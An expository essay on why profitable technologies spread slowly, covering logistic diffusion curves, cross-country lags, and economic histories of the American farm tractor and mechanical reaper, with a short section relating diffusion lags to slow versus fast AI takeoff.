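# Why profitable automation spreads slowly, and what that implies for AI takeoff

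## What a diffusion lag is and how it is measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology among its potential users over time. A diffusion lag is the time that some part of this spread takes. Economists most often report the 10–90 lag, which is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. For machines and production methods, this lag is usually decades long.

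Simple economic theory predicts that a firm trying to minimize its costs will buy a cost-saving machine as soon as one is on sale, or after whatever delay the cost of adjusting justifies. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri contrast this prediction with the historical record and note that most economists have responded by adding frictions to the theory, such as the time users need to learn or resistance from groups that stand to lose. They use the American farm tractor to argue that a long lag can arise without any such friction. Whether a given lag is puzzling depends a good deal on when measurement starts and how "profitable" is defined.

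### Dates and profits

Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in distinguishing invention (the first demonstration that something can work), innovation (its first commercial use) and diffusion (its later spread). Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated controlled nuclear fission in 1942. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began generating commercial power about fifteen years later, and by the 1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied roughly a fifth of US electricity. Saying that nuclear power took half a century to spread therefore wrongly counts the fifteen years before it was commercially available as part of diffusion. Such a delay is not unusual. Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the gap between invention and innovation typically ran from 15 to 40 years.

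The date by which half of the eventual users have adopted a technology comes later, and they may not use it intensively until much later still. Intensity of use is the share of an adopter's relevant work that the technology does. If half of all firms own a machine and it does a tenth of the relevant work in each, it does 5% of the work overall. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, notes that a 50% adoption rate among firms is little guide to a technology's economic impact if most of them barely use it.

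"Profitable" is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a machine rents for $6,000 a year and does work that now costs $10,000 a year in wages. It is profitable in the sense that it saves $4,000 a year on the task. But suppose switching also costs the firm $30,000 in retraining, rearranging the workshop and output lost during the change, and the savings last ten years. At 10% interest, those savings are worth about $24,600 today, so the firm loses money by switching.

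A firm can do better by waiting even when switching now would more than cover every cost of changing over. With a changeover cost of $20,000, the same firm comes out about $4,600 ahead. If the cost will fall to $15,000 next year, switching then would leave it about $8,700 ahead in today's money, so it should wait. An outsider who looks only at the $4,000 will think the delay is irrational in both cases.

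### The logistic curve and the 10–90 lag

Plotted against time, the share of users who have adopted a technology often traces an S: slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, and the logistic curve has been the standard description since. Its formula is

Y(t) = k / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here Y(t) is the number of users at time t, k is the number who will eventually use the technology, m is the year when half of them are using it, and b sets how steep the curve is.

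Write F for the share Y/k. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[F / (1 − F)] = b(t − m)

The ratio F/(1 − F) is the number of adopters per holdout, and its logarithm rises by the same amount, b, every year. That makes the time between any two shares easy to find. At 10% there is one adopter for every nine holdouts, a ratio of 1/9; at 90% the ratio is 9. It has to grow by a factor of 81, which takes

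10–90 lag = ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b years

Going from 1% to 50% raises the ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/b, or about 4.60/b, years. In an earlier, longer version of the same essay, Grubler (1995) observes that this takes about as long as the 10–90 lag. It actually takes about 5% longer.

| | 10–90 lag of 15 years | 10–90 lag of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness b | 0.293 | 0.146 |
| Years from 1% to 10% | 8.2 | 16.4 |
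| Years from 1% to 50% | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| Growth at the midpoint, in percentage points a year | 7.3 | 3.7 |

A technology with a 30-year lag therefore takes sixteen years to get from 1% to 10%, long enough for sensible people to dismiss it. Reaching 1% takes additional years. The logistic curve has no starting date, because the share approaches zero as one goes back in time but never reaches it, so the 10–90 lag leaves out the whole period in which a product is on sale but hardly anyone buys it. That period can be long. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) dates the tractor to 1892 and puts it on only 4% of American farms in 1920.

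The ceiling k is also unknown while a technology is still spreading, so a million users may be a tenth of the eventual total or nearly all of it. Grubler fitted the curve for American canals after their growth had ended. The fitted ceiling of about 4,000 miles is close to the 4,053 miles in operation at the peak in 1851, and the curve gives a midpoint of 1835 and a lag of 31 years.

A good fit to an S-curve doesn't show why a technology spread as it did, because different processes can produce the same curve. It appears if users copy their neighbours, as in an epidemic, but also if users differ in size or skill and a falling price makes the machine worthwhile for one group after another. The S-curve fits best when diffusion is measured by counting adopters. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies no longer follow a logistic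 path once the measure includes how intensively adopters use them.

### What surveys of many technologies have found

Manuelli and Seshadri report that the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Saul Lach found an average 10–90 lag of 15 years for 21 innovations. *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1993), the working-paper version of that research, estimates that new products spread at a pace of 4.3% of the potential market a year.

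Grubler's survey is much larger, at 265 cases from the United States, and other authors often cite it for the claim that most lags fall between 15 and 30 years. His own wording is weaker. That range holds the largest number of cases, but the mean is 41 years and the standard deviation 42, because a long tail of processes took a century or more. The sample also mixes machines with social changes such as the spread of literacy and the fall in infant mortality. Someone who wants a typical figure for equipment should probably trust the 15-to-30 range more than the mean, and should not trust either very far for a particular machine, as single cases show:

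| Technology (United States) | 10–90 lag in years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4 to 12 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Cars in place of horses | 12 | Grubler |
| Catalytic converters | 12 | Grubler |
| Basic oxygen furnaces (steel) | over 20 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Railway network | 55 | Grubler |
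| Surfaced roads | 64 | Grubler |

The lags follow a rough pattern. Hybrid corn, a seed that farmers buy again each year, has one of the shortest. Cars and catalytic converters both have a lag of 12 years, which Grubler attributes to the working life of what they replaced, since horses and cars both last about ten to twelve years. Networks built mile by mile have some of the longest lags.

All these figures come from technologies that succeeded. Grubler remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of nonstarters. Nineteenth-century Americans took out more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, and the problem ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. An invention that nobody adopts has no 10–90 lag, so it never enters a survey. A forecaster can therefore use the surveys to estimate how long a technology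 takes to spread if it becomes standard, but not how likely it is to become standard. A smaller bias runs in the opposite direction, because researchers seldom document brief phenomena such as clothing fashions, which would add many short lags.

### Lags between countries, and whether they have shortened

Other research measures the lag between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country. This lag includes the years before first sale and leaves out most of the spread after arrival, so it is not comparable with a 10–90 lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Studies of more technologies produced similar estimates: *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies,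 and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026 working paper) put it at 41 years for 31. The working paper estimated that the basic oxygen furnace reached the average country 14 years after its invention. That is much less time than the furnace took to go from 10% to 90% of use.

Arrival lags have shortened. In a draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that they shortened throughout the past two centuries, so the trend began long before computers. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later a technology is invented, or by two-thirds over a century. Their average lags include 51 years for the telegraph, 39 for cars, 14 for cellphones, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

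Some of that decline is an artefact. The mobile-network data end in 2023, so a technology that first went on sale in 2009 cannot have a measured lag of more than 14 years, however slowly it is reaching the remaining countries. The sample also favours technologies already widely used in both rich and poor countries, and a recent invention meets that standard only if it spread fast. For 4G, the data count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The choice of starting date can instead lengthen the measured lag. Electric vehicles have a lag of 37 years largely because Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype of 1973.

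Evidence that technologies now spread faster *within* a country is thinner. WIPO cites a study of 31 electrical household goods introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved, partly because incomes had risen. The buyers were households, which don't have to reorganize production to use a new product. Grubler doubted that there was any general acceleration. He warned in 1995 that records of short processes get better towards the present, which alone could make the average pace of change seem to rise.

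Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in when technologies arrived, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology at 47% of the Western level. So an early arrival date is weak evidence of heavy use. Generative AI arrived faster than any other technology on record. According to WIPO, people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, but that does not measure how much they used it for work.

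### Slow and fast AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms the economy or far exceeds human ability. A slow takeoff takes years and has large visible effects along the way, while a fast one takes months or a few years and comes with little warning.

Writers define a "slow" takeoff differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that could be checked against economic statistics: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At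 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be an economic upheaval without modern precedent.

Christiano's test measures output, and AI adds to output only where people use it. Other definitions measure what AI is able to do. In the model that Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises, the researcher Tom Davidson measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and estimates that it will take about three years. This measure does not require any employer to have installed the system.

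The two kinds of measure can disagree in either direction. *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that steady growth in a small part isn't visible in the total until late. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI-driven part is 0.2% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. Over three years, total output goes from 100 to 105, then 126, then 309. It more than doubles in the third year, with no four-year doubling before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test even though the AI-driven part grew at a constant rate.

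In the opposite case, ability runs ahead of use. Suppose an AI system can already do a job well and spreads along a logistic curve with a 10–90 lag of 15 years. Nearly 16 years after it reached 1% of the workplaces that will eventually use it, half of those workplaces would still be doing the job the old way.

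## Why farmers waited for better tractors and higher wages

American farmers could buy gasoline tractors starting in 1902, yet fewer than one farm in four had one in 1940. Most relied on horses and mules. Farms had more than 24 million of these animals in 1910, or three or four for the average farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) cites an official estimate that about 1,000 gasoline tractors were in use that year. By the 1920 census there were 246,139, according to Commercial Motor's *American Farming Statistics*.

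The number of tractors reached about a million in 1929, levelled off in the Depression and passed 4.5 million by 1960. Horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, collected the census figures on ownership and also estimated how much of the available horsepower came from each source:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
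|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 97% |

The two measures of diffusion were far apart in 1930, partly because larger farms bought tractors first. Farmers who bought a tractor also rarely sold all their horses at once. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept draft animals. Measured by horsepower, diffusion took a little over 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

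Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers had less reason to buy a tractor in 1925 than in 1950, because the tractor of 1925 was a much worse machine and lower farm wages made working with horses cheaper. Comparing tractor prices leaves out both changes. The real price of a mid-size tractor fell steeply between 1910 and 1920, and in the 1940s and 1950s it was about what it had been in the 1920s. Many economic historians reasoned that if a tractor was a good buy in 1950, it had probably been one in 1925 too, and concluded that farmers had been too slow. Some blamed a shortage of credit.

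The first gasoline tractors weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and were useful mainly for plowing hard, dry ground and for threshing. The Fordson, which Henry Ford introduced in 1917, was the first successful small tractor. After 1922 International Harvester offered a power take-off, a shaft that drives the towed equipment directly from the engine. Deere added a power lift in 1927, so farmers no longer had to raise the plow by hand at every turn. Rubber tires arrived in 1932, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them.

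Smaller changes, such as better air filters, mattered too. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer who had bought a tractor early, told Olmstead and Rhode that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year. According to White, tractor design settled around 1938, and tractors then changed little for 30 years except in size and power.

### The value of waiting

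Waiting can pay when the price of the machine is falling, as well as when the cost of changing over is falling. For example, a machine might cost $100, never wear out and save its owner $15 a year. At 10% interest, those savings are worth $150 today, so buying now leaves the owner $50 ahead. But if the price will be $80 next year, someone who waits will be $70 ahead then, which is worth about $64 today, or about $14 more than buying now.

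Owning the machine for a single year costs $10 in interest and $20 in lost resale value, because the price of a new one falls from $100 to $80. The farmer would spend $30 to save $15. Buying makes sense once the yearly saving exceeds the interest plus the expected fall in price. Here, any expected fall of more than $5 justifies a delay.

If the price keeps falling by 20% a year, the buyer should wait until it is below $50. That takes four years, and the price by then is about $41. The machine would have paid for itself at any time in those four years.

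Improving quality has the same effect as cutting the price. If the price stays at $100 but next year's model does 25% more work, the price per unit of work falls to $80.

Tractor buyers did face losses of this kind. In 1922 Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395, so a farmer who had bought one just before the cut lost up to $230 in resale value before the machine had any wear. Farmers may not have expected such cuts, however, and the sources contain little direct evidence that they delayed buying because of them.

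### The model

Manuelli and Seshadri build the loss from waiting into the price of tractor work. They imagine that every farmer rents tractors by the year in a perfect market. The owner must then charge enough to cover interest, wear and the fall in the tractor's value as better ones appear:

rent = p × [1 − g(1 − d)/(1 + r)] + extra running costs

Here p is the price of a new tractor, d is yearly wear, r is the interest rate, and g is next year's price per unit of quality divided by this year's. The extra running costs are the added fuel and repairs an older tractor needs to do the same work as a new one. With no wear, 10% interest, no extra running costs and g equal to 0.8, a $100 machine rents for $27.27, paid at the start of the year. That is equivalent to paying $30 at the end of the year, which is the cost of ownership in the example above.

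To use the formula, they needed a measure of quality, so they took 1,345 observations of prices and specifications, covering almost every model on sale from 1920 to 1955, and estimated how much buyers paid for features such as horsepower, weight, gears and rubber tires. By this measure, the average tractor's quality more than doubled over the period, and quality per dollar rose by about 50%. The real price of the average tractor still rose slightly because farmers were buying much better machines.

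A gain of 50% over 35 years is about 1.2% a year. Even if all of it had come in the first fifteen years, it would have been under 3% a year, which adds little to the cost of owning a tractor. Most of the fall in the quality-adjusted price came before the mid-1920s. Farmers could therefore have put off many purchases in the first fifteen years or so because they expected a cheaper or better tractor, but this is a weak explanation for the farms that still had none in 1940.

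The second element is the cost of horse work, much of which was wages. Someone had to drive the team, and to feed and care for the animals even on days when they did no work. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of labor a year in the fields and another 760 million in the care of animals.

Rising wages therefore increase the cost of horse work faster than the cost of tractor work. Suppose that plowing an acre with horses costs $1.00 for the animals and $1.00 in wages, while a tractor costs $1.70 for the machine and fuel and $0.40 in wages. Horses are cheaper, at $2.00 compared with $2.10. If wages double and the tractor stays the same, horses cost $3.00 and the tractor costs $2.50, which makes the tractor a sixth cheaper.

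Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. So farmers had little reason to save labor until the 1940s.

The third element is how readily farmers switch between inputs when their relative costs change. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated three:

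| Choice between | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Tractor work and horse work | 5.46 |
| Tractors and labor, in producing tractor work | 1.7 |
| Horses and labor, in producing horse work | 1.1 |

The first is very high. If tractor work becomes 10% cheaper relative to horse work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 78%. The other two mean that when wages rose, farmers with tractors could increase machinery per worker more easily than farmers with horses could.

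Together these elements can produce an S-curve even if no farmer makes a mistake or lacks money. Suppose the relative cost of tractor work falls by 2.5% a year. The logarithm of the ratio of tractor work to horse work then rises by 5.46 × 0.025, or about 0.137, every year. This gives a logistic curve with a 10–90 lag of 4.39/0.137, or about 32 years, which is close to the lag in the horsepower figures. Farmers keep some horses throughout because the two kinds of work are close but imperfect substitutes.

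### Fit and counterfactuals

Manuelli and Seshadri ran the model with the actual prices, wages and interest rates of 1910 to 1960. The predicted number of tractors follows the real one closely, including the S-shape. The model does less well on horses. Wages rose so much after 1940 that it predicts a much steeper fall in the number of horses than took place. It predicts farm employment and land prices fairly well, though Manuelli and Seshadri had not tried to fit either series year by year. The correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.73 for employment and 0.67 for land prices.

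They then removed one cause at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, especially after 1940, but they give no percentage for this case. In their abstract, they call wages the more important cause. These results don't obviously support that ranking, since the model still predicts most of the tractors when wages stay flat. The 1910 quality level is also an extrapolation, because their detailed data begin in 1920.

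*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) provides evidence for the wage mechanism that doesn't depend on this model. It studies the Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many Black residents left the flooded counties for good. Landowners there had depended on their low-wage labor, and over the following years they modernized and adopted more capital-intensive farming than landowners in similar nearby counties that hadn't flooded. The same machines were on sale in both places, so the loss of cheap labor probably explains the difference.

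### Are frictions really unnecessary?

Several of Manuelli and Seshadri's assumptions make their frictionless result narrower than it sounds.

The model's most conspicuous assumption is that rental markets are perfect, though this is not its least realistic one. Olmstead and Rhode show that farmers commonly hired a neighbor's tractor. Between 1905 and 1909, about 44% of the plowing done by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada was for hire, and in surveys from 1915 to 1922 at least 40% of tractors did some work for hire. By 1940 nearly a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and many of them probably hired the power they needed. But farmers in the same district tend to need their plowing done in the same few weeks, so hiring a tractor is a poorer substitute for owning one than the model assumes. The assumption also rules out from the start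 the possibility that a farm could be too small to justify a tractor.

The model also takes prices and tractor quality as given. Manuelli and Seshadri say they ignore any friction that might have slowed the tractor's improvement. If manufacturers were slow to design a good tractor, the delay in adoption still counts as frictionless, because farmers responded sensibly to the machines on sale.

The real price of a horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors were partly responsible, because each farm that switched made horses and feed cheaper for the rest. Manuelli and Seshadri found that fixing horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changed their results, since the horse itself was a small part of the cost of horse work. That test does not cover feed, which was a larger expense.

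The model fits the data closely partly because of how Manuelli and Seshadri set it up. They chose parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also adjusted overall productivity every year to make predicted farm output equal actual output, and estimated the elasticities from the same record of tractors and horses that the model reproduces. If farmers were learning slowly while tractors became relatively cheaper, some of the effect of that learning would appear in the estimates as easy substitution. The result depends heavily on the elasticities. When all three are set to 1, the model predicts far too few tractors.

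Two other omissions concern the pace of change. The model has no adjustment costs, though Manuelli and Seshadri say that using five-year averages of prices and wages partly substitutes for them. It also leaves out the government's limits on how many tractors manufacturers could build during the Second World War. White thinks that without those limits, production would have peaked much sooner than 1951, when it reached 564,000 tractors. So for several years in the 1940s, some farmers who wanted a tractor at the going price could not get one.

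Olmstead and Rhode compared states between 1920 and 1959 and found that falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explain about 22% of the rise in tractor ownership, measured on a logarithmic scale. Larger farms explain about 8%. They attribute most of the rest to a general time effect, which combines improvements in tractors with the spread of information about them. Better tractors fit Manuelli and Seshadri's account, while the slow spread of information is a friction, and the regression can't separate the two.

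Changes in tractor quality and wages can plausibly explain much of the delay, so its length alone does not establish that farmers were irrational or that markets were failing. The model does not rule out frictions.

### Tractors for wheat and tractors for corn

Another weakness of the quality measure is that it treats a tractor as equally good for every farm. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) argues that much of the delay came from the tractor's limited scope, meaning the range of jobs it could do.

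The Fordson could plow a bare field, but it sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it could not weed growing corn without destroying the crop. Gross cites a 1922 engineering study which found that such tractors could do 77% of the field operations in raising small grains such as wheat, but only 38% of those in row crops such as corn.

A tractor that did 38% of the work did not cut costs by 38%, because the farmer still had to keep most of the horses. According to the same study, a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor could not do, and five or six horses could work the entire farm. Buying a tractor therefore saved one or two horses at most. Another engineer estimated in 1922 that about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had tractors.

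International Harvester had begun work on a general-purpose tractor by 1919. Its executives voted to stop funding it in 1921, and the project survived only because the company's president had set money aside. The tractor, called the Farmall, went on general sale in 1925. It was tall enough to clear the crop, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows, but it could still plow and harvest. Deere followed with a general-purpose model in 1928 and Allis-Chalmers in 1930. Fixed-tread models like the Fordson made up 96% of production at the four largest manufacturers from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85% from 1933 to 1940.

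If scope mattered, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and later where they grew corn. Gross tested this with census data on about a thousand counties in twelve Midwestern states. For each county, he took the shares of farmland in wheat and in corn in 1925 and measured how much the share of farms with a tractor rose over the next five years and then over the next ten. Looking at changes within a county removes the effect of fixed differences between counties, such as soil. The crop shares date from the start of the period, so they cannot be affected by farmers later changing crops because they had bought a tractor.

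The table gives the extra rise in tractor ownership, in percentage points, that went with each additional 10 percentage points of farmland in a crop:

| | 1925–30 | 1930–40 | 1925–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Corn | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The pattern reverses almost exactly, so the corn counties, though late, had caught up by the end of the fifteen years.

Wheat and corn counties differed in other ways that might explain this sequence. Gross added controls for farm size, numbers of horses, spending on labor, mortgage debt and interest rates, climate, distance from dealers and New Deal relief. These controls reduced the gap between wheat and corn by about a quarter in the first period and increased it somewhat in the second. The gap was smaller but still clear in the states that led in adopting hybrid corn.

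He also considered whether the mechanical corn harvester, which needed a tractor to pull it, had led Corn Belt farmers to buy tractors. In Iowa, tractor ownership rose from 29% to 55% of farms during the 1930s, but only about 10% had a harvester by 1940. The tractors' ages also fit the scope explanation. In the 1940 census, farms with tractors in corn counties were much less likely to have one built before 1930 and much more likely to have one built after 1935.

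These results show a gap in Manuelli and Seshadri's measure of quality, which is based on what buyers paid for each feature. In their estimates, a row-crop tractor sold for about 3% less than another tractor of the same power, weight and other characteristics. Their index therefore doesn't count as an improvement the one feature that made a tractor practical on a corn farm. An average of this kind can track the national total without explaining why half the Midwest bought late. Corn growers in 1922 could not have replaced their horses with a Fordson at any price, so they were not waiting for it to get cheaper.

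Wages still matter in Gross's account. During the 1940s, tractor ownership rose fastest in counties that grew little wheat or corn. Tractors were changing little by then, but the Midwestern farm population fell by about 20% during the war. Gross suggests, but could not test at county level, that the shortage of workers pushed these farms to catch up. On this view, wages can affect how fast farmers buy tractors only once the tractors suit their work.

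Gross also offers a reason why the general-purpose design came late. Plows and grain harvesters already existed in 1917, so a tractor for wheat farms had equipment to pull from the start. A tractor for corn also needed new equipment, and a company that designed one would share the gains with whoever made that equipment. Ford left equipment to other firms, while International Harvester made its own and could keep more of the profit. If Gross is right, the tractor's slow improvement was partly a market failure of the kind that Manuelli and Seshadri set aside.

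To measure how much tractors' limited scope delayed adoption, Gross estimated what would have happened if they had spread through corn land as fast as they did through wheat land. Ownership in the Midwest would have been 25.7% higher in 1930, and the labor saved would have equalled about a tenth of the region's hired farm work. By 1940 the difference would have almost disappeared. The estimate assumes that corn growers with a suitable tractor would have bought at the same rate as wheat growers, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the data. Even so, ownership would have risen only from about 26% of Midwestern farms to about 32%. Two-thirds would still have had no tractor, including many that grew wheat and could have used a Fordson for most of their work.

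## Why the same machine pays on one farm and not on another

Whether a tractor made or lost money on a Midwestern farm depended partly on the farm's crop and size. A machine costs its owner nearly the same in interest and depreciation whether it works 50 acres a year or 200, but it saves labor on every acre.

Call the yearly fixed cost F, and call the saving on each acre s, after fuel and other running costs. A farm of A acres gains from the machine if s × A is greater than F, or

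A > F/s

The threshold size is the smallest farm on which the machine's savings cover its fixed cost. If the machine costs $300 a year and saves $2 an acre, the threshold is 150 acres. A 100-acre farm would lose $100 a year by owning one, and a 200-acre farm would gain $100.

If the yearly cost falls by a third, to $200, the threshold falls to 100 acres. Every farm between 100 and 150 acres now has a reason to buy, although the machine works no better. The threshold would also fall to 100 acres if the cost stayed at $300 and higher wages raised the saving from $2 to $3 an acre.

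How many buyers this adds depends on how many farms lie between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the median farm has 75 acres of grain and about two-thirds of farms have between 41 and 137 acres, with a few much larger. (Formally, the logarithm of farm size follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6.) The threshold starts at 300 acres and falls by 5% a year:

| Year | Threshold in acres | Farms above it |
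|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 10 | 180 | 7% |
| 20 | 107 | 27% |
| 30 | 64 | 60% |
| 40 | 39 | 87% |
| 50 | 23 | 98% |

The threshold falls by the same percentage every decade, but adoption rises by 6 percentage points in the first decade and 33 in the third, because most farms are near the middle of the range. The result is an S-curve. Its 10–90 lag is

10–90 lag = 2.56 × σ/g

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of farm size and g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the threshold. Here the lag is 30 years. If the threshold fell by 10% a year, it would be a little under 15.

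Every farmer in this example already knows about the machine, which sets the threshold model apart from the explanation most economists accepted in the 1960s. The economist Edwin Mansfield had justified the logistic curve in 1961 by supposing that news of an innovation spreads like an infection, through chance meetings between users and non-users. The economic historian Paul David assumed instead that farmers knew about the machine and bought it as soon as it was profitable. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls that he didn't think this assumption was realistic, but made it because it showed more clearly how differences among farms could delay adoption even when farmers were informed.

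### The mechanical reaper

In 1966, David first applied the model to the reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting ripe grain. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but most farmers kept cutting grain by hand for twenty more years. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), the McCormick family sold two machines in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859, McCormick and his brothers sold more than 5,000.

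David argued that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul A. David*, list three changes he thought had altered this by the mid-1850s: farmers had cleared more land and planted more grain, the price of a reaper had fallen, and harvest wages had risen during the Crimean War boom. By David's estimates, the average farm's grain acreage was about 21 acres below the threshold in 1849–53, but only about 5 acres below it over the next four years. Many more farms than before were now large enough.

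Alan Olmstead, another economic historian, disputed almost every part of this account, including its numbers. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), he argued that reapers wore out sooner than David had assumed, typically in five years or less, and that farmers paid higher interest. In 1860 one manufacturer charged $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, which works out at 29% interest a year.

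Both corrections raise the yearly cost of a reaper, and together they raise David's threshold by about 93%, according to *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (Olmstead 1979). A higher threshold helps explain the slow sales before 1850, but it makes the later boom harder to explain, since fewer farms would have been large enough for a reaper to pay.

His more serious objection was that farmers shared machines. In random samples from McCormick's sales ledgers, 24% of the machines sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859 went to two or more people buying together. Other owners cut grain for hire. McCormick claimed in his 1849 advertisements that many buyers had earned back the price in one year by harvesting for their neighbors.

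If farmers share a machine, the threshold applies to their combined acreage of grain. In the example above, two farmers with 75 acres each could buy the $300 machine together and break even. A farmer who hires a contractor by the acre has no fixed cost and only needs to compare the contractor's price with the saving per acre.

Sharing a machine is also difficult, because someone has to move it and, as with tractors, neighbors tend to need it at the same time. These difficulties probably varied from place to place. Richard Pomfret found no record of Ontario farmers sharing a reaper. In Pomfret (1974), *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, he sampled farms in three counties and found that those most likely to cooperate were seldom next to each other, which mattered because reapers were heavy and the ground was uneven. He admitted that this was far from proof. Olmstead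 thought that moving reapers around the flatter Midwest cost little.

Olmstead also objected that the reaper of the 1830s was a crude prototype. Early machines were so heavy that they needed several teams of horses, and many farmers had only one. Attempts to add a seat for the man who raked the cut grain off the platform unbalanced the machine. Kirby reapers of the late 1850s had a cutting bar that moved independently and so was less likely to break when it hit something. McCormick began making self-raking reapers in 1861, and by 1864 they were two-thirds of his output. A self-raking machine needed one operator instead of two, so it saved more labor per acre and lowered the threshold.

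David's later account is closer to Olmstead's on this point. In 2003 he wrote that McCormick's original design had needed a significant improvement, which McCormick patented in 1845, before smaller farms could profit from it.

Farm size was partly a result of buying a reaper. A farmer who depended on hired hands had to limit the grain he sowed to what he could be sure of harvesting, and a reaper removed that limit. Tractors later had a similar effect. Gross cites a 1930 survey in which nearly a third of the farms visited were working more land because they had a tractor. Comparing farm sizes after adoption will therefore exaggerate how much size caused adoption.

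Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, returned to the question with much more data on the early buyers. A surprisingly large number had small farms, and local markets for reaping had helped the machine spread quickly. They concluded that a separate threshold for each farm was not a useful way to explain the reaper's spread.

### What survives of the threshold

A weaker version of David's argument survives these objections, because sharing machines reduced the advantage of size but did not remove it. Guinnane and Wright accept that later research has gone against the simple model, but they point out that in the 1860 census, farms with more land clearly used more machinery.

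The model also fits adoption better when it uses the full range of farm sizes. David had compared the threshold with average grain acreage. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, compared it with the distribution of acreage between 1850 and 1870, and the model reproduced the S-shaped path of adoption. When Pomfret removed one cause at a time, he found that better reaper design mattered most, then larger grain acreage, then changes in wages and prices. David had ranked prices above farm size, and Pomfret thought this was because David had looked only at averages.

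The exact numbers depend heavily on the interest rate. Pomfret assumed 6%, for which he had no Canadian evidence, and 5% would have made the model predict more reapers than the census counted. His finding that the effect of each cause depends on the others is probably more robust. A rise in wages that would have added few buyers in 1850 could add many once the threshold farm size had reached the range where most farms were clustered.

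Many farms above the calculated threshold still did not buy a tractor. Gross reports a study that put the threshold in the Corn Belt at 100 acres in 1929 and found that only about half of the farms above it had a tractor. Many of these farms grew corn, and most tractors on sale before the late 1920s were poorly suited to that crop, so the true threshold for these farms must have been higher.

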